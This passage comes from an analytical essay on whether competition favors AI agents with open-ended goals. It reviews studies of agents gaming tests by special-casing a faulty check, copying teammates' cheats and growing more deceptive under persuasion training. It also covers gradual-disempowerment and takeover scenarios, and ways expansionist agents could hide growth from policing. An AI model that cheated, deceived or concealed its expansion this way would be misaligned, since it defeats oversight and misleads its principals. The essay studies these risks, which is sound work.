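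These results held when users played four times as many games per generation. Stronger selection generally left fewer collective users. However, the simulation has no reputations, communication or rules. Willis and colleagues suggest adding such institutions wherever many agents share a resource.

An agent can also be unselfish and still have an open-ended goal, such as always wanting more for its group. The experiment therefore tests whose gains an agent pursues rather than whether its goal is open-ended. For bounded agents, it suggests that restraint in using a shared resource is harder to sustain when thousands of strangers use it.

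### Models that compete for an audience

Selection can also act on what a model writes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version, and in one variant on the readers' comments as well.

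The table shows results for the variant with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another AI model checked the messages for harm.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
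| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of these six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Such inventions seem to correlate with persuasiveness, much as errors correlated with brevity in the arithmetic market.

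Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and they depend on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The gains in persuasiveness look more reliable, since human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training a control model on randomly chosen versions would show how much of the harm came from the audience's choices.

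In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions based on the results. A Qwen model raised its win rate from 12% to 56% under rules that allowed deception, and its lies became more frequent and more serious. GPT-5 went from 6% to 48% under rules that didn't mention deception, and it also became more deceptive. No agents were eliminated or copied, so these changes came from learning rather than selection in a population. Evidently, an agent that knows what wins can adapt without its rivals being eliminated.

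### Cheating that spreads without selection

In Vaid's experiments on cheating, the behavior spread without anyone removing or copying agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that recognized the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

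Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer judged the work and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the share of agents who cheated after seeing a cheat fell only to 34%.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It reached only 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model. The effect appeared in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

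The habit of cheating didn't persist well. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat had a 70% cheating rate on a second problem, compared with 32% for the others. But when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. Premise 3 requires a trait to reach successors, and most of the increase in cheating disappeared at the handover.

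A shared archive can preserve a behavior that individual agents would lose. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents came across the trick while looking for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

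Imitation and selection could reinforce each other. If a company kept only the agents that passed every test in Vaid's experiments, it would keep only cheaters, and new agents would then have the cheaters' code as their example.

### When selection favored cooperation or useful work

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes selected agents by wealth, and later generations were sometimes more generous. Twelve agents took turns deciding how much to give to a partner, who received twice the amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but each could see how generous its partner had recently been. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

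Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. The starting level of generosity seems to have mattered, since first-generation donations averaged at least 50% in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew and less than 50% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that Claude's newcomers were simply more generous than the survivors whose advice they read. A neutral condition is meant to detect this kind of bias.

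Every agent in this experiment was told to end with as many units as possible, which is an open-ended goal. In some populations, the agents that ended with the most units were generous. Agents can therefore pursue an open-ended goal without being ruthless when they know one another's records.

Prisoner's dilemma tournaments had more mixed results. In this game, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each and two who defect earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Against a partner who answers any defection by defecting forever, cooperating scores at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is at least 50%. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let strategies multiply in proportion to the square of their score relative to the average, so one that scored 20% above average grew by 44% before rounding. Google's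 Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, and in one tournament they eliminated OpenAI's more trusting model. But Anthropic's Claude was even more cooperative than OpenAI's model and did better when all three competed, so cooperation alone doesn't explain who lost.

Selection by wealth can also improve agents' work. In Qi, Su and colleagues' *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents with narrow roles bid for the right to take the next step on a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and correct solutions bring in money from outside. Bankrupt agents disappear and rich ones produce modified copies. On a set of mathematics problems, one population's accuracy rose from 15.9% to an average of 43.9% across runs, and to 57.0% in the best run. This market rewarded correct answers directly, unlike the one that charged only for tokens.

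Wealth gave agents very little power in that economy, though. Qi and colleagues fixed each agent's bid when it entered, so a rich agent couldn't use its savings to outbid others. An economy in which agents could reinvest freely might favor different traits.

The evidence on violence is much weaker. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents in a small grid world where they had to gather food. In one run where they competed only to survive, they attacked one another 76 times and three survived. In another run, half the agents could propose reproduction and the other half could accept or refuse, and there were no attacks. But Pasichnyk ran the second version only once, on a smaller grid and for 40 turns instead of 60. Offspring inherited attributes such as strength, not strategies, so the difference reflects how one model reacted to two situations more than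 what selection favored.

Agents may also reproduce without being told to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a similar world with plentiful resources did so, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Reproduction was an option in that world, so this isn't evidence that agents elsewhere would look for ways to copy themselves.

### The experiment that is missing

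There may be no published experiment in which agents with bounded goals compete against agents with open-ended ones. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) comes closest in design. Its agents have different moral outlooks and gather resources, reproduce and die in the same world, but the outlooks differ in how agents treat others, not in whether they ever stop wanting more.

Pilgrim and colleagues' market could serve as a template, with several changes:

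1. **Goals.** All agents use the same model and start with the same balance. Some have the goal of earning 2,000 units for their principal and then stopping, while others have the goal of earning as much as possible.
2. **Reinvestment.** Agents can spend their balance on copies, computing power or security, or pay it to their principal. In the original market they couldn't spend it at all, so wealth had no way to compound.
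3. **Patience.** Some open-ended agents must pay out everything they earn, and some bounded agents must build a large reserve before they stop. This would separate the effect of the goal from the effect of reinvesting.
4. **Outcome.** The researchers measure each lineage's share of all resources as well as its number of copies.
5. **Surroundings.** Some versions include customers who can switch agents, rivals that can attack, or losses that can ruin an agent.

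The experiment would need to be much larger than the original. If one agent in 20 began with an open-ended goal, its lineage would have to grow about 12 percentage points faster per round than the others to hold half of all resources after 25 rounds. If it grew only 2 points faster, it would need about 147 rounds. Luck also matters in small populations. Even without selection, that agent's descendants would eventually take over in 5% of runs, so ten runs would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such takeover.

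Part of the result would be true by construction, because agents that stop earning lose share to agents that don't. But the experiment would test the argument's assumptions. Agents with bounded goals might not stop at their target, or might start to arm themselves when a neighbor grew large. Agents with open-ended goals might leave their money idle.

A neutral condition, with rewording but no competition, would be especially useful here because rewording alone could change the goals. A careless rewrite can easily drop the words "and then stop", but is less likely to add them. If 1% of rewrites removed the limit and 0.1% added one, about 91% of agents would eventually have open-ended goals without any competition.

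## What if the open-ended goals belong to firms and people instead of their agents?

An experiment of that kind would vary the agents' own goals. But a company can grow without limit even if none of its agents has an open-ended goal, as long as it starts a new agent whenever an old one finishes. Premise 1 would then be true because of the company or its owner, even if the developer had built only bounded agents.

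### How jobs that end can produce growth that doesn't

Suppose a company with $100,000 sells reports written by AI agents. Each job takes a month and costs $1,000 in computing and advertising. The agent brings in $1,100, pays all of it to the company and shuts down. The company commissions 100 jobs in the first month and 110 in the second. If it keeps finding customers, it will be running about 314 jobs a month after a year and about 30,400 after five years, when it will have $30.4 million. A single agent with an open-ended goal would have the same amount if it started with the same money and earned the same returns.

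No agent in this company ever controls more than $1,100. An inspector who examined the agents one by one would correctly conclude that all their goals were bounded. The company's policy of reinvesting is what continues from month to month, so premise 3 depends on that policy and not on the agents.

Each agent still faces a little instrumental pressure, since it needs to stay on and keep its $1,000 until the report is sold. Whoever chooses the next job faces much more. A growing company benefits from long chip leases, cash reserves and friendly legislators, and it can pursue each of these through tasks that end, such as signing a lease for 500 chips or drafting a letter against a licensing bill by Friday. The agents that do this work gather resources and influence because someone told them to. Even resisting shutdown can be a bounded task, if an agent is told to keep a service online until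 the end of the month.

The chain has one safeguard that a single open-ended agent lacks, because the money returns to the company every month and someone could then decide to stop. But the company might give that decision to a manager agent told to commission as many profitable jobs as it can afford, and that agent would then have an open-ended goal. The company could also use a short script that starts a job whenever the balance exceeds $1,000. It would grow just as fast, even though the script has no goals in any interesting sense.

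Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small version of this arrangement. An AI shopkeeper called Claudius ran vending machines in the company's offices under an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set limited targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. One of the manager's messages, which ended with "Build the empire," gave a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter.

### Labor and the values that direct it

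In the talk on competition discussed earlier, Carlsmith separated three things that usually go together: labor, the values directing the labor, and what those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. In the report company, the agents supply the labor and the owner's values direct it. The owner might value art, a family or simply a larger company.

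Carlsmith expects human labor to become uncompetitive in nearly every job once AI is advanced enough. He doesn't think human values would necessarily lose too, because AI agents could earn money and fight battles on people's behalf and hand over the proceeds. But those people would then be competing through their agents, so selection would act on the people's goals.

Selection among people should be weaker than selection among software, because a person who wants ever more money can't be copied and their heirs may prefer to spend it. A company can keep the same reinvestment policy through several generations of owners and managers, so premise 3 is more plausible for companies than for individuals.

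### Whether a firm has goals at all

A firm can act on a judgment that most of its directors reject. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a data center only if demand will rise and loans will be cheap. The first expects both, the second expects only the rise in demand, and the third expects only the cheap loans. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the company builds, although two directors think it shouldn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used cases like this to argue that a group can have attitudes of its own.

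A company can also keep growing because of rules and roles that nobody designed to make it grow, even if everyone involved has bounded goals. For example, a manager might want the bonus that comes with higher revenue but plan to retire at 60, and a pension fund that owns shares might need a certain sum to pay its members.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, studies processes that persist whichever agents carry them out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Critch avoids calling such a process an agent because he thinks that would be confusing. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, suggested in a comment (as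 tkgilbert) looking at the structure of a market, such as its monopolies, regulation and unions, before looking at what particular firms do.

The argument from selection doesn't depend on whether firms have goals, because a firm can be expansionist without one. The question matters more to someone trying to stop a firm from expanding. Persuading or replacing the founder might be enough if the growth comes from the founder's ambition, but if it comes from the bonus plan, the next manager will probably behave the same way.

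### The case that obedient agents are no safer

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seeking power. They start from the reasons economies serve people now. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but companies and governments also need them as workers. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. Their argument continues roughly as follows:

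1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't.
2. Wages shrink, and people's spending shrinks with them unless governments redistribute income on a new scale. Consumer choice then has less effect on what companies produce.
3. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of more automation. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens.
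4. People may remain comfortable while losing their say over most resources. In a worse version, AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities.

Every agent in this account could have a bounded goal and do exactly what its principal asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They also claim that companies resisting the pressure will eventually be displaced. This is a version of premise 2 for firms, and the economics of firm survival only partly supports it.

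They also assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The assumption looks reasonable so far, at least on tests of running a business. New models keep breaking the record on a simulated vending-machine business, with no sign of a plateau (technews, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, 2026).

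Critch tells a more extreme story about a "production web" of automated companies. Managers adopt software that makes more profitable decisions than they do, and companies that refuse it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another and eventually need nothing from anyone else. People get cheap goods, so they struggle to show harm in court. By the time they agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

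In one of Critch's variations on the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalizing people and also reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what that level would be in a given industry.

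One objection is that a company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders would be just as automated and efficient, and would have no reason to use up the shareholders' oxygen. In Critch's story, however, the companies' real objectives came out of training, are opaque, and only loosely amount to "maximizing production". So the story is partly about AI systems with the wrong goals, which makes it weaker evidence that obedient, bounded agents would be dangerous. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on opaque objectives. People who own no shares could lose their income and influence even if every agent obeyed its owner, and the owners could still waste resources in a race that all of them would prefer to stop.

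### Why people and firms may be easier to stop

A court can hold a company responsible for what its agents do. In November 2022 a man asked the AI support agent on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after booking. The airline refused to pay and argued before a tribunal that it wasn't responsible for the agent's statement (D'Souza 2026, *Principals*). The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay. D'Souza wants AI systems that can take responsibility themselves. That would give up part of the advantage of having a company to hold responsible, since a court would have to find some way to make an AI system pay.

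Governments can also tax companies. A 25% tax on profits would slow the report company's growth from 10% to 7.5% a month, leaving it with about $7.7 million after five years instead of $30.4 million. The growth gap would be smaller, and the government would have money to spend on everyone else.

A court could easily stop the report company altogether by freezing its bank account. Within a month, every agent would have finished its job and shut down. No agent would have a reason to copy itself to another country first, because it would have no use for money after its job was done. The owner might well resist, but would have to act through lawyers, lobbyists or orders to the agents, all of which take time and leave evidence. An agent with an open-ended goal could have its own reason to resist, and might hide its preparations from both its principal and the court.

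Owners can also be persuaded, and many are satisfied with fairly little, like the American founders who wanted to keep their businesses small. This helps less than it seems, because selection can favor open-ended goals even if only a few owners never have enough. Taxes and lawsuits are more useful here because they also apply to those owners.

Both tools depend on a government that is willing and able to use them. Kulveit and colleagues expect growing companies to weaken that willingness. In one of Critch's versions, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either do the same or become less important. People are therefore better off early on if the open-ended goals belong to firms rather than agents, but this advantage shrinks once the firms are rich enough to influence the rules.

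### How businesses run by AI agents have done

The best-known trials come from Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. Its first was *Project Vend*, a vending-machine project with Anthropic. Anthropic described such a business as a good preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources". In the original instructions, quoted by Willison, the agent, Claudius, had the task to "generate profits". The instructions limited the size of its orders but didn't specify how much profit would be enough.

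Claudius lost money at first. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention. By December 2025, after Anthropic introduced newer models and better tools, few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The AI manager helped little, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better.

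Agents have found larger businesses harder to run. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, a shop in San Francisco and $100,000. By September $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

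A café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Andon Labs told its agent Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, to run a profitable and friendly café on a budget of $21,000. Within about a month, Mona had spent over $16,000, including on 3,000 rubber gloves, and taken in $5,700 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). In November, customers still made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café made in sales (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

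The latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had three models invent online businesses and compete to make the most profit. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents had bank accounts, debit cards and web hosting, and could start sub-agents. They couldn't send unsolicited messages to customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

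| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first largely by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Claude sold much more but spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in. Astra's caution was sensible if it couldn't find a profitable business, but 77 hours is a very short time to build one, and the early spending on advertising might have paid off in a longer contest.

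People set the goal in all of these trials, and it was nearly always to make a profit, with no upper limit. This counts against the bounded-goal objection. Customers may want limited things from an agent that books flights, but people who hand a whole business to an agent seem to routinely give it an open-ended goal. The agents still didn't behave like expansionists. Claudius gave away stock and discounts, which Anthropic attributes to the model's training to be helpful, and Claude Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form. Gemini invented birth dates twice but lost the most money.

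Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the money, so they stood to keep any profit and had to absorb the losses. They could also stop the agents easily. Claudius had no way to pay suppliers and had to check with a person before each purchase. When employees convinced it that one of them had been elected chief executive, the project's overseers took back control. Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs handled all its computing and back-end systems. An agent that costs more to run than it earns depends on someone else's money, and any of these businesses would have closed if its owner had stopped paying.

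These conditions may not last. Andon Labs expects its shop and café to become profitable eventually, according to technews. A profitable business would need no subsidy, and an owner who received money from it every month would have little reason to check what it was doing. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened Pion, its platform for AI-run businesses, to outside users on a waiting list. The company acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and it wants strong automated monitoring in place first. It also worries that a misaligned AI could spend its earnings on aims of its own.

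### Limits written into a company's structure

A company's founders can try to limit its aims from the start. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

This limited investors' gains but not the company's size. Profits above the caps would have gone to the company's nonprofit owner, whose goal was also open-ended, though perhaps much better than the investors'. Its purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and it could always use more money to pursue that.

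The caps lasted about six years. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they had made sense when a single AI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, had also made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, replacing the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its board. In this case competition, or at least the need to raise money to compete, helped remove a limit the founders had chosen.

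OpenAI's for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The law doesn't require such a company to stop growing, and a company can give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024, about a year after it was founded. A company with a bounded aim would need something stricter, such as a charter requiring it to fund one hospital, hold a fixed reserve and pay out everything else.

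Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it designed a trust with no financial stake in the company to elect a majority of its directors. In November 2026 it was heading for a stock market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). The listing would bring in shareholders who bought mainly for the returns, and the trust might then have to defend the company's purpose against their strong interest in faster growth.

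## Do others join forces against agents that visibly expand?

A company can drop limits that its founders chose, as OpenAI did with its profit caps, more easily than limits that outsiders impose. Rivals, customers and neighbors have more reason to resist an expansionist as it grows, so premise 4 could be true while expansionists are small and become false once they are conspicuous. Coalitions of such opponents have stopped many would-be rulers, but they have often formed too late.

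### A penalty that grows with size

Suppose expansionists' annual growth rate would exceed everyone else's by d without resistance, and that resistance lowers it by k times their share of all resources, x. Their advantage is then d − kx, which falls to zero at x = d/k. With d = 0.08 and k = 0.2, resistance lowers their growth rate by 2 percentage points when they hold 10% of resources. At 40%, it eliminates their 8-point advantage, and their share stops growing.

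The penalty makes little difference early on. Expansionists who start with 1% reach 20% after about 50 years instead of 40. The penalty also never eliminates them, because it is almost zero when they are small. A high enough fixed removal rate would eliminate them. If the growth gap is 30 points, a penalty of this strength never stops them.

Others may fail to stop expansionists if they react to each one's size separately rather than to expansionists as a group. Three equally large expansionists could then all keep growing until bounded agents had nothing left, because none of the three would ever reach the 40% threshold.

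A coalition also weakens as its members lose resources. If the penalty depends on the coalition's share as well, it becomes kx(1 − x), which is largest when the two sides have equal shares. The table compares the two versions of the penalty for a growth gap of 8 points.

| Strength of resistance, k | Where expansionists stop if the coalition keeps its strength | Where they stop if it weakens as it shrinks | Share beyond which the weakening coalition can't stop them |
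|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | They don't stop | – |
| 0.4 | 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 11% | 89% |

A coalition that weakens therefore has to form early enough. With k = 0.4, it can hold expansionists at 28% indefinitely, but if it forms after they pass 72%, they will take over anyway.

### How foraging bands restrain the strong

In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) says he thinks humans are inclined to form hierarchies, as chimpanzees do, but that in small foraging bands the weak unite to dominate the strong. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

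To test the idea, he searched published accounts of hundreds of small societies for cases in which people punished someone for trying to dominate them, and for cases in which someone had succeeded in dominating the others. Useful accounts were scarce, so he took whatever he could find instead of drawing a careful sample. His survey is therefore good evidence that these punishments occur on several continents, but not good evidence of how often they work.

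The punishments become harsher as the threat grows. The !Kung of the Kalahari may mock a man who acts superior by calling him "Big Chief". If ridicule fails, a band may ignore a leader's orders, stop speaking to him, replace him or move away without him. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his plans became almost suicidal. As a last resort, some bands kill a man who terrorizes them.

Boehm notes that whoever first speaks up against a violent man may be risking his life. To lower this risk, the band may agree together to kill the man and ask one of his own relatives to do it, so that no family has to take revenge. Hunting weapons also lower the risk, because they let even a weak man ambush a strong one or attack him in his sleep.

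Boehm found temporary tyrants among nomadic foragers but no lasting hierarchies. A handful of settled foraging societies and chiefdoms had lasting hierarchies, and the general trend for the past five thousand years has been toward hierarchy. An overbearing leader in a nomadic band doesn't control the food supply, and his followers can leave. A company that owns the data centers its critics rely on is in a much stronger position than that leader.

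### Coalitions of states

States are a closer parallel to rival AI companies or agents because they have no ruler above them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought states check one another almost automatically. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes his claim that "in international politics, success leads to failure", because a state that gathers too much power provokes the others to oppose it.

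This theory grew out of modern European history, so testing whether it holds everywhere requires cases from outside Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined such cases in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. The same project produced a book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), with eight case studies that include Assyria, Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas before and after Columbus. For each case, the researchers asked whether power stayed divided among several states, and whether states tried to check the strongest one by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying its methods. Asking both questions allowed for the possibility that states resisted but something else overwhelmed them.

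Kaufman and colleagues write that one state came to dominate "over and over again". Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that a balance of power is the normal condition. Coalitions can still be useful, since one may delay domination for centuries before it fails, but these cases are strong evidence against relying on one to form.

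Whether others join forces against an expanding agent also depends on how it expands. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) studied alliances over the past five centuries. European states frequently joined forces against a dominant land power, but leading sea powers attracted more allies than opponents, and had fewer opponents as their lead grew. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, while land powers want their neighbors' territory. An AI company that expands by selling useful services resembles a sea power, and its customers may welcome its growth.

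### Why coalitions fail

Suppose that an expansionist threatens a hundred hospitals equally, and that every dollar they spend on opposing it saves them $5 in total. A hospital that spends a dollar gets back only 5 cents, so each would rather let the others pay, even though all of them would gain if everyone paid. If one hospital instead had more than a fifth of the total at stake, it would be willing to pay alone, so the agents most likely to oppose an expansionist are large. But a large opponent may be an expansionist too, and Kaufman and colleagues point out that states resisting one dominant power can make it easier for another to become dominant.

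Ancient China shows several of these problems at once. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* describes five states that tried to dominate the region over more than three centuries and failed because others resisted or because they overreached. The state of Qin then reorganized for war by giving land to its registered men, taxing nearly everything they produced beyond subsistence and making them liable for military service. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of the 95 wars that involved a great power. Its rivals responded jointly only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not decisively, and by 221 BC it had conquered all its rivals.

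The other six states had trouble seeing Qin as the main danger. It had long been weak, so its claim that it only wanted to regain its old position was fairly believable. Another state, Qi, looked more threatening until 288 BC, and four years later an alliance crushed Qi. Qin was clearly the greatest threat only after that, and by then the others had lost too much to stop it. They had also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars.

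Qin also used bribes and deception against its opponents. In 312 BC it was weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allies. It offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory to abandon the alliance, but handed over only 6 after he did. In 247 BC an alliance led by a general from the state of Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him.

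Chu's king at least expected a reward for changing sides. Schweller calls this bandwagoning for profit. The term would also describe a chip supplier that refuses to join a boycott of an expanding agent because the agent is its best customer. The supplier may know that it will regret this in ten years, but it gains nothing by turning down the order if its competitors would take it anyway.

A coalition that usually stops attempts at domination may still fail eventually. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, it has only about a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row. A single failure may be enough, because an expansionist that wins once may be able to prevent another coalition from forming.

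### How bodies police their cells

Animal bodies control growth much more reliably than states do. Bodies have evolved many defenses against the runaway cell division that Lewontin described. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, reviewed reports of cancer and similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. They describe cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation:

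- limiting how often cells divide;
- dying when the body no longer needs them;
- doing a specialized job;
- sharing food and oxygen;
- maintaining the surroundings that cells share.

The controls work well but not perfectly. In more than 9,000 post-mortem examinations of animals, 2.8% of the mammals and 1.9% of the birds had cancer. Whales and elephants have less cancer than their large number of cells would suggest. Aktipis and colleagues had predicted that larger, more complex bodies would have more defenses against it. Researchers have examined over 380 naked mole rats and found no malignant tumors. In contrast, a cancer of the blood cells affects up to 95% of some populations of softshell clams in autumn.

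Free riding is much less of a problem inside a body. The review *Cancer* explains that normal body cells give up their own reproduction to help spread the genes they share. Much of the policing also happens inside each cell, where several overlapping checks can halt division or make the cell kill itself. These checks respond to abnormal growth, so they can stop a single cell long before it becomes a tumor, while a coalition that reacts to size would respond only once the tumor had formed.

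Developers could build similar checks into AI agents. If a check fails in one agent out of a thousand, about 10,000 agents in a population of ten million will escape it. If each agent has three independent checks that fail this often, probably none will escape all three. But keeping the checks independent is difficult. Mutations usually damage one cell at a time, while a faulty update could disable all three checks in every copy of a model at once.

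Aktipis and colleagues note that the immune response often helps a tumor grow by causing inflammation. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, advanced cancer cells may even start cooperating again, this time to benefit the tumor. Expansionist agents could likewise form a coalition against the agents that police them.

### Restraint, or expansion that looks harmless

Policing might favor agents that hide their expansion, just as safety tests can favor misbehavior they don't detect. Suppose that openly expanding agents hold 90% of expansionist resources and agents that conceal their expansion hold the rest. Without policing, both would outgrow bounded agents by 8 percentage points a year, but policing reduces the open agents' growth by 20 points and the hidden agents' by only 2. After 16 years, expansionists' total resources have fallen by about 60% relative to bounded agents'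 resources, which would look like a success. But the hidden agents keep outgrowing the bounded ones, and about 38 years after policing began, expansionists' relative total is back to its original level.

An expansionist agent could hide by dividing itself among many companies, each too small to alarm anyone, or by keeping its reserves in its customers' names. It could also claim, as Qin did, that it is only catching up. These disguises require few resources, but if hiding slowed an agent's growth by another 6 points a year, the hidden agents in the example would no longer gain on bounded ones.

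In foraging bands, a leader has to give up more to hide his ambition. Leaders know they must appear modest, and some plainly dislike it. Boehm cites a report that Arapaho chiefs, whose people wanted them to be strong toward whites and humble at home, hated having to be humble. But foragers also expect a leader to be generous, and among the Assiniboin the chief tended to be the poorest man in camp. A man who secretly wants to dominate everyone but gives away all his food has nothing to build power with, so in practice he is restrained whatever he wants.

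Policing should therefore favor agents that are really restrained when it requires them to give up resources, for example by paying out their profits every year under an auditor's supervision. If it requires only a reassuring statement, it will favor agents that are good at making them.

### Bounded agents as police

Boudry expects that people will need docile, domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones, though he notes that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for either side. AI police could watch many more transactions than human inspectors could. Whether they would have a reason to do so depends on their goals.

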